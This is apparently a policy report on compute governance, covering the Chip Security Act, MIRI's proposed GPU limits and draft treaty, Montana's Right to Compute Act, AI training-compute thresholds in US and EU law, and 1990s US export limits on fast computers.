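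Senators pressed Jensen Huang about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said he had seen no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company denies wrongdoing. But he also said that Nvidia's inspectors often found computers still in boxes weeks or months after delivery. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* quotes him as saying, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed.

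A ping would not have found those chips, because a computer in a box cannot reply. A rule requiring chips to report within a set time after delivery might have exposed the problem, as might an audit that the customer had no right to refuse. The amendment would allow both measures but does not specify either.

### Where the bill stands

Supporters have attached the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By November 2026 the Senate's version included both it and the AI OVERWATCH Act. On the day of the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, gave the last approval needed to keep both in the final version that House and Senate leaders were negotiating. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the measures had undergone "minimal changes" and that negotiators expected to release the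 package within days.

As of early December, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which is closer to the flexible duty in the June amendment than to the 2025 bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If this one becomes law in December with the amendment's deadlines intact, Commerce will have to issue its final rule by the end of 2027.

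## Proposals to register or license GPUs, and right-to-compute laws

The Chip Security Act would track chips exported from the United States. A few private proposals would go further by having governments track, register or cap chips that people own at home. Most of their authors believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, which explains why they accept drawbacks that other supporters of compute rules do not.

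### From "all GPUs" to eight H100s

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the broadest demand. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay published in TIME on March 29, 2023, he called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, lowering the cap over the years as training algorithms improved. He also wrote, "Track all GPUs sold." Taken literally, that includes the card in a gaming PC. He probably had large purchases in mind, since the next sentence concerns a country secretly building a GPU cluster, but he set no minimum.

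The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a US hardware register. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, combined permits for advanced AI systems with hardware monitoring, civil liability and emergency powers (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The monitoring part called for detailed reporting on "high-performance AI hardware", according to *The Dawn of Regulation*, a summary of the bill. How many private owners such a register affects depends almost entirely on how the law defines high performance. The group presented its successor bill of April 2025 mainly as a set of testing requirements.

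In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests a much more specific limit. In the book's online supplement, they respond to an objection about controlling how many advanced AI chips individuals can own, and accept that something would be lost if it became illegal to own "more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". The limit covers only unmonitored chips, so a company could still own thousands under supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the low number by arguing that a limit that is too high could kill everyone, while one that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, who would have to spend at least $270,000 on nine H100s to break it.

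That argument justifies a low limit only if its assumption about the danger is correct. It also sets no lower bound, since the same comparison would favor a limit of four chips over eight, and one over four. The case for leaving out ordinary computers rests on a separate claim. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, says that governments could monitor AI chips with minimal impact on consumer hardware, because these chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. But that comparison is with ordinary processors, and the gap with gaming cards is much smaller. An H100 has only about 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and 80 gigabytes of memory against 32.

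A contributor to the supplement conceded much of this in an online discussion. The contributor expected desktop GPUs marketed for AI, which often come within a factor of three of data center chips, to count as AI chips under MIRI's draft treaty and become controlled. The contributor thought banning the best consumer GPUs would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be very damaging or impossible. The contributor held these views weakly and said that the treaty leaves the definition to a technical body.

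### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the treaty in full. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, to the development of AI that could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, say that the political will for it does not exist and call their numbers best guesses.

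The treaty would limit both training and hardware. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance, submit the code and data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

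The treaty regulates "covered chip clusters", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s (a combined total processing performance, or TPP, of 253,184, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory). Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would then have to keep a register of each chip's type, location and serial number, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, although a small company might have to move its machines into someone else's data center and use them remotely.

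Owners may keep smaller holdings where they are, provided they do not combine them, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would still make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and the commentary applies this to sales above one H100-equivalent. Selling three RTX 5090s to one customer would exceed that threshold. The drafters considered registering every such chip but decided against it.

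The treaty's broadest clause would bar members from selling chips made on a 28-nanometer process or finer, even non-AI chips, to countries outside the treaty without authorization and tracking by the technical body. This would include the processors in modern phones and laptops, though it is unclear whether the clause also covers finished phones. A treaty about superintelligence can extend this far once it also tries to stop non-members from building their own AI hardware.

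### The limits in gaming cards

The book's limit of eight H100s is the lowest of these figures, and the treaty's commentary says that its own limit might have to fall to the same level. Using the treaty's TPP of 15,824 per H100:

8 × 15,824 = 126,592

126,592 / 6,700 ≈ 18.9

So at most 18 RTX 5090s stay within the limit. The table gives the largest number of each product that would stay within each limit, measured by TPP. The last row uses the 36,000 TPP figure for a newer data center chip from the discussion of rented computing.

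| Product | TPP each | Limit of 8 H100s | Limit of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | 35 | 70 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 23 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 18 | 37 |
| Newer data center chip | about 36,000 | 3 | 7 |

Almost no household owns 19 RTX 5090s. At the card's launch price they would cost about $38,000, and at full load they would draw about 11 kilowatts, far more than a household socket can supply. Scher and colleagues are therefore right that nobody would cross the threshold with a few old games consoles. But some animation studios, university laboratories, former cryptocurrency miners and hobbyists who rent out their machines do own that many fast cards.

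The treaty's definition of a cluster covers chips that are "physically co-located" even if nobody has connected them to work together. The drafters' examples include three H100 servers in the same building. An internet café with 38 RTX 5090 computers would also qualify if gaming cards counted as AI chips. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI, and according to the commentary, any chips above the limit need monitoring if someone could configure them to train or run AI. The memory test might catch still smaller groups. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio desktop came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use, so three of them would exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The treaty leaves a precise definition to an annex, which could exclude all of these machines.

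The row for newer data center chips is more worrying for ordinary researchers. A standard server holds eight such chips, so a university that bought one server would exceed the treaty's limit.

The training limit could also apply to people whose machines fall below the hardware limit. The drafters calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, eight RTX 5090s would take about five weeks. A student could own such a machine without telling anyone but would need approval from two governments' inspectors to train a model on it for six weeks.

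### Why the limits would fall

The authors of the treaty expect that without a ban on AI research, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of three each year. The monitored cluster size would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same protection. Sixteen H100s equal about 38 RTX 5090s, so the limit would reach a single gaming card after

log 38 / log 3 ≈ 3.3 years

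Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose banning research on better algorithms partly to avoid the need for such monitoring. Their plan would thus protect personal computers by restricting what researchers may study, and that protection would be only as effective as the research ban.

The ban would probably not stop algorithms from improving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes after corresponding with the treaty's drafters that they would still improve by 50% a year. To offset that, the limit would have to fall to one RTX 5090 in about nine years, and the drafters think the halt could last decades. The limit could instead stay the same and give less protection, but the treaty makes it easy to lower. The head of the technical body could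 lower a limit at once for security reasons, and the change would last 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, examined another challenge to the limits, which is that a developer might split a large training run among many sites, each small enough to escape registration. This would normally be far too slow, because home internet connections carry thousands of times less data than data center links. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends a compressed summary of its changes, and the sites average them before continuing.

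Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and gave the evader difficult conditions. Each site could have only as much computing speed as 16 H100s and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and the whole run had to finish within 740 days. The simulator reduces the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor, which reflects what the sites lose by working apart:

equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency

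It then applies a second discount for quality. Each site usually has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the evader trains a model too small for the amount of computing used.

| Training run | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Compute after the quality discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
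| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is the most damaging to the treaty and the best supported. It involves two sites and a model of 91 billion parameters, and in 2026 another team reported training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. The last row is much less well supported, because the simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates up to 250 times beyond that. Even if the estimate is right, the evader would spend $3.8 billion to get the equivalent of about 2 × 10^25 efficiently used operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. His conclusion that such runs can match current frontier models is therefore hard to reconcile with his own table. The figures also assume that thousands of secret sites go undetected for two years.

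Rahman recommends a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per cluster, since evaders could otherwise pick chips with a lot of memory for their speed. He describes the treaty as counting only speed, but its text now includes the same memory limit, so the drafters appear to have tightened it. He estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 run by about half and require five times as many sites for the same quality. It would not affect the cheapest way to evade the treaty's ban, which uses two sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes each. Cutting the limit to eight H100s would barely change the evader's hardware bill. It would mostly double the number of sites, giving more people a chance to report the scheme, and halve what everyone else may own.

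Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a registry that records who possesses each AI chip and checks its location. He rejects caps on internet speed as an extreme burden on the public. The registry would intrude most on private ownership because it would track individual chips instead of large clusters. He rates the registry's burden as low, which is plausible for data center chips. But he points out that an evader can mix old, unregistered hardware with new chips, which gives a future regulator a reason to register older and cheaper cards too.

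His claim that the memory limit would spare ordinary users also needs qualifying. He says that research workstations and rendering farms fall well below it and that only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes would have to register, but his limit is 1,280 gigabytes. A rendering farm with 38 RTX 5090s would stay under the memory limit but exceed the treaty's speed limit.

### What governments have proposed

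No government appears to have proposed licensing personal computers or registering citizens' gaming cards. American officials and legislators have instead written rules for companies and very large facilities. The licensing framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in 2023 would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an oversight body. Its licensing clause did not cover who may own a computer.

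The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024), a Senate bill, would have covered data centers able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or more than 100,000 RTX 5090s. The bill would also have made major vendors of advanced AI hardware check their customers, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, which acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass. Biden's AI order used the same threshold for reporting clusters. That threshold is more than 3,000 times the treaty's.

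The fear spread partly through news coverage of policy papers. The Tom's Hardware article *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* told PC enthusiasts that a 2024 paper on governing compute by Sastry and colleagues discussed a global chip registry and remote kill switches. It left out the paper's proposed exemption for small-scale compute. A reader commented, "Don't let them gimp consumer hardware." Readers who thought a government had proposed this were wrong, but they had better grounds for expecting pressure in that direction, because the most restrictive private proposals include limits that their proponents expect to lower.

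### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some state legislators have tried to block such rules in advance. Montana was the first state to enact a right-to-compute law, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports. State senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill, and the governor signed it on April 16, 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to those "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." American courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and normally reserve it for laws that burden fundamental rights, such as free speech. Ordinary business regulation only has to be reasonable. The legislature justified applying the stricter test to computing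 by finding a right to own and use technology within the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution.

"Computational resources" covers nearly everything, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and even analog tools. A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples:

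- making critical infrastructure facilities controlled by AI adopt a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances caused by data centers

The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing a catastrophe also qualifies. It would then have to show that no milder rule would work, which is hard for a danger that has not yet appeared.

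The act also requires anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a risk management policy after putting the system into use. An earlier version required the ability to shut the system down, and the enrolled bill's old title still mentions this. The remaining duty is weak. It applies to systems involved in a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it.

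The act does little against the proposals that probably worry its supporters most. It binds only state and local government and expressly does not preempt federal law, which a state could not do anyway. BIS's export rules, the Chip Security Act and any federal law carrying out MIRI's treaty would all apply in Montana unchanged. A later legislature could also repeal the act or pass an exception to it. The preamble says that federal and state governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on private computing, but it does not give examples.

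The act's practical effect is more likely to fall on state rules for AI companies and local rules for data centers. It protects privately owned computers, however many there are, so a company with 100,000 GPUs can invoke it as readily as a hobbyist with one. A county can rely on the nuisance exception to limit a data center's noise, but if it caps the center's electricity use to hold down other customers' bills, it may have to prove that the cap is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Critics of right-to-compute laws worry about such cases, and about state safety rules for frontier developers, which a company could challenge as restrictions on the use of its own computers. Supporters can answer that the test only requires officials to justify a rule, and that a well-drafted safety law should pass it. A state might also argue that the words "for lawful purposes" exclude any use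 that another law has already forbidden. If a court agreed, the act would lose most of its force.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts bills for states to copy, adopted a model Right to Compute Act similar to Montana's. Ohio legislators introduced their own version, and New Hampshire legislators proposed an amendment to the state constitution. Unlike Montana's statute, an amendment would bind later legislatures, though federal law would still override it.

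## Training-compute thresholds and ordinary developers

The state safety rules that a company might challenge under a law like Montana's apply only to developers whose training compute passes a threshold. Lawmakers like this test because a developer can estimate the compute before training begins. It is also meant to spare ordinary people. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, a threshold lets regulators aim at potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. Whether it does so depends on where the threshold is set, which compute counts toward it and who may change it.

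### The thresholds

| Law | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency, from 2027 |
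| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26, including later modifications | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | Developer may contest the presumption of risk | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | In force | 10^23, as an indication | Model can generate text, speech, images or video | European Commission, in its guidelines |

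These thresholds trigger different duties. Above 10^26, Biden's order made companies report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Above 10^25, the EU requires companies to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, among other duties (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

California's SB 53 sets two tiers of requirements (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

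The bill was originally broader, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the changes. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill stopped covering models below the compute threshold. Legislators also removed a proposal to let the Attorney General redefine, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send recommendations to the Legislature every year, so widening the law will take a public vote. The Legislature found that models from smaller companies may someday pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

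New York narrowed its law too, except in one respect. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a later amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test and removed the cost condition from the definition of a frontier model. That condition would have protected small firms as computing got cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations someday costs $20 million, a start-up that pays for one will be a frontier developer in New York, though subject only to the lighter duties. The act also lets a new state office write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

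### What the thresholds cost

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, or 40% of its peak. For the lowest threshold:

10^23 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 70,000 GPU-hours

Rental prices for H100s vary with the contract and the market. The table assumes $2.50 an hour, and its costs rise or fall in proportion to that price.

| Training compute | GPU-hours | H100s to finish in 100 days | Rent | Who could pay |
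|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 29 | $175,000 | A small company, a university laboratory with a grant, a rich hobbyist |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 2,900 | $17.5 million | A start-up with large investors, a government program |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 29,000 | $175 million | The biggest AI companies and a few very well-funded start-ups |

Renting the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations costs between roughly $100 million, the figure used in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), and the $500 million implied by Sastry and colleagues' assumptions. This covers only the final run. Failed experiments, staff and data add to the cost, so a developer who can just afford the rent usually cannot afford the project.

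No ordinary developer will reach 10^25 or 10^26 operations by accident, but many organizations can reach 10^23, the threshold in two of the rules. The biology threshold in Biden's order was the more demanding of the two. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, used about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024, ten times that threshold. The drafters set the number low because a small model trained on genetic data might help someone design a pathogen, but as a result the order covered firms far smaller than OpenAI.

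In the EU, training compute of 10^23 operations is only a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. A developer who places such a model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly under a free license are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A university spin-off that spends $175,000 on computing could therefore fall under the AI Act, though a few people could handle its duties.

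Falling computing prices add to the drift described earlier. If the price of an operation halves every two years, then in six to seven years a run of 10^26 operations will cost what a run of 10^25 costs now. Heim and Koessler expect a fixed threshold to cover less well-resourced developers as prices fall, which would make the requirements more burdensome and oversight more expensive. They also see a case for lowering thresholds as algorithms improve.

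Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate frontier companies instead of models. California's revenue test partly does this, since falling computing prices alone don't subject a firm to the heavier duties. But a small firm with a dangerous model would also escape them.

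### How many developers the laws cover

Pistillo and Villalobos counted models at the end of December 2024, using public estimates. They found none above 10^26 and about 20 above 10^25, from fewer than 20 organizations. Fewer than 40 organizations had passed 10^24, and hundreds of models had passed 10^23.

Those counts are out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 in early 2025, and it counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so any current count is a guess. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the obvious candidates for California's heavier duties, and New York's law will probably cover much the same group. The EU's systemic-risk rules presumably cover more companies, perhaps a few dozen worldwide. Biden's order and SB 1047 cover no one because neither is in force.

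For now, the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds do not affect ordinary developers. Their effect on people who adapt a model that somebody else trained is harder to determine.

### SB 1047 and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new data, for example to answer legal questions. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training, and it is how most small developers work with large models. Pistillo and Villalobos count more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one popular website alone.

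SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the Attorney General sue those that didn't. Small developers feared that adapting one of these models would make them responsible for it. They also feared that companies such as Meta would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if the law held the companies responsible for what strangers did with them.

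A May 2024 draft gave them another reason to worry because it also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, cheaper models would have matched that performance, and the law would have spread to smaller firms without an amendment. The final bill dropped this clause and required a model to cost more than $100 million as well as use more than 10^26 operations.

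Legislators also set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who adapted a covered model would become responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs about $52 million, so almost every small developer was exempt. Another amendment limited the duty to be able to shut a model down to copies that the developer still controlled. Without that amendment, no developer could have complied after publishing a model's weights.

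Part of the worry about open releases remained. Below the fine-tuning threshold, an altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause catastrophic harm. These harms were extreme, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, so an ordinary adaptation posed little legal risk to Meta. But no company can test every change that strangers might make, and a cautious one might have kept its best models closed. Small developers would then have lost access to those models, even though the law did not bar them from using them.

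Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its effects were never observed. He questioned whether cost and compute were the right test and argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. Small developers had reason to welcome the veto, but a law based on Newsom's argument could cover them directly.

SB 53 avoids most of the dispute by relying on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a law that mainly requires large developers to write safety protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the state. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but its definition of a frontier developer counts only compute that "the person has used". A hobbyist who spends a few GPU-hours fine-tuning a Meta model trained with 10^26 operations is therefore not a frontier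 developer. That clause protects far more people than the revenue test does, and a future amendment could remove it without changing any of the law's numerical thresholds.

### The EU's rule for people who modify models

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

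A third of the original compute is far more than fine-tuning usually takes. Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at around 1%, and the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models at about 14%. A third costs about $5.8 million for a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations, but about $58,000 for one trained with 10^23, which a small company might well spend. The Commission reduces the burden by limiting the modifier's duties to the modification, so the company would document its own changes and data but not the whole model.

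### How developers can stay under a threshold

Both sides of the SB 1047 dispute mostly assumed that the compute used in the main training run, or pretraining, determines what a model can do. That assumption has weakened because developers now improve models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores, and by letting the finished model work longer on each answer. Ball notes that many thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

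In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They reasoned that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, were based on pretraining, that fine-tuning used little compute by comparison, and that downstream developers fine-tune models so often that constant remeasurement would be impractical. The last reason still holds and matters most to ordinary developers. The claim that fine-tuning uses little compute has held up poorly, since xAI indicated in 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

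Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to make a model more capable while staying under a threshold:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer trains a model to just under the threshold, then keeps training it under another name.
- **Reuse.** A new model learns from an older one's outputs, a technique called distillation, which can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to ten.
- **Expansion.** A developer enlarges a trained model and trains mainly the new parts, saving 20% to 76%.
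- **Inference.** The finished model spends 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each request, which can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute.

They found no company that had used any of these techniques to avoid regulation, and each technique has good commercial uses. But a regulator who sees a model below the threshold perform like one above it will want to cover that model too, however its developer trained it.

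### Proposals to count more

For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it toward the US threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this from a published scaling law. To be confident that more training has made a model better in general, a developer needs its error to fall by about 2%, and that requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. The rule would have little effect on small developers. Fifteen percent of a 10^26 run costs more than $15 million by the paper's estimate, and a smaller model would still have to reach 10^26 in total.

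Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals on reuse carry more risk. One would regulate models of any size that learned from a model above the threshold, including a tiny model that a student trained on a chatbot's answers. Researchers and small companies often distill large models, and their own paper mentions a well-known example, Orca, which a team of six built. The alternative is to divide the threshold by ten whenever a developer reuses a model, which would lower it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Students would still be spared, because training at those levels is too expensive for them.

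New York's legislators tried a version of the first idea in the original RAISE Act, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. That buys about 3 × 10^24 operations at $2.50 an hour, a thirty-fifth of the main threshold. The amendment removed the clause, so the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos identified remains open. A developer can distill a frontier model in New York without coming under the law as long as the new model stays below 10^26 operations.

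### Counting inference

Existing thresholds ignore inference, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows for the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary rules. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a model trained with 10^24 operations used a thousand times the normal compute per request, regulators would treat it as if it had been trained with 10^26.

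They concede that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding. In those fields, extra inference can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, so a model trained with 10^22 operations could count as one above the US threshold. Training such a model costs about $17,000. Hundreds of models exceed 10^23 operations and more exceed 10^22, too many to monitor. The developer may not control whether a model counts as above the threshold, since anyone who downloads an open model can decide how long it runs for each answer.

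*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) suggests that cloud companies watch for customers whose inference compute exceeds the compute used to train the model by a set margin, and report them to regulators unless they are trusted parties. Caputo writes that this would be "more intrusive" than checking for large training runs, because someone would have to learn what the customer was using the compute for. He would consider it only if risks rose sharply, and he doubts it would work if dangerous uses need no more compute than harmless ones.

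Because Caputo's trigger depends on the model's training compute, a business that ran a small model heavily could pass it long before a business that ran a large one. A customer-service company using a model trained with 10^22 operations would use that many operations running it after $17,000 worth of rented computing. Regulators could avoid this by adding a fixed minimum, such as 10^25 operations, below which no one has to report.

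Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rest on technology that major AI companies already use commercially. But that rating assumes a cooperative company and a user without great resources, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a government determined to evade them. Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Controls at cloud companies don't reach people who run models on their own machines, so they would mostly monitor customers who had not tried to hide.

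## US export limits on fast computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers by their speed. In 1999 Apple began selling a desktop computer that exceeded a limit Congress had written into law less than two years earlier. Falling prices may similarly let small developers exceed a fixed training threshold one day.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

From 1991 the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the speed their processors could reach if nothing slowed them down. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the system repeatedly. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that a higher MTOPS score meant more raw speed but did not show how fast a machine would run any given program.

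A computer with several processors scored slightly less than the sum of its parts. Manufacturers' figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) put Intel's 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon at 1,283 MTOPS, and each further processor in the same machine added about 1,100. A computer with eight of them therefore scored:

1,283 + 7 × 1,100 = 8,983

In 1992, exporters needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Few machines were that fast, and American firms made almost all of them. The Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

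In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three groups. Buyers in Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, where the limit was 10,000 MTOPS. In the 50 Tier 3 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but military buyers and those connected with weapons programs could get only up to 2,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing.

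The number of licenses Commerce issued for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military, and some officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to do so.

### The 1998 defense act

Soon after the United States loosened its rules, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty over the case and paid $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems machine also turned up at a Chinese army research institute in Changsha. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

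The act required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 country. Officials then had 10 days to object. If any did, the notice became a license application. Otherwise the sale could go ahead. *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), put the act into effect that February. For each transaction, an exporter had to fill in the license application form, which the agency expected to take 52.5 minutes, and report the buyer's name and address within 30 days of shipping. Commerce also had to check each computer after delivery.

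The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS figure only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months. He could still raise the 7,000 MTOPS license limit for civilian buyers immediately.

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam." The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, countered in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that companies were shipping only about two affected computers a week, citing testimony by the Commerce Department's own export chief, William Reinsch.

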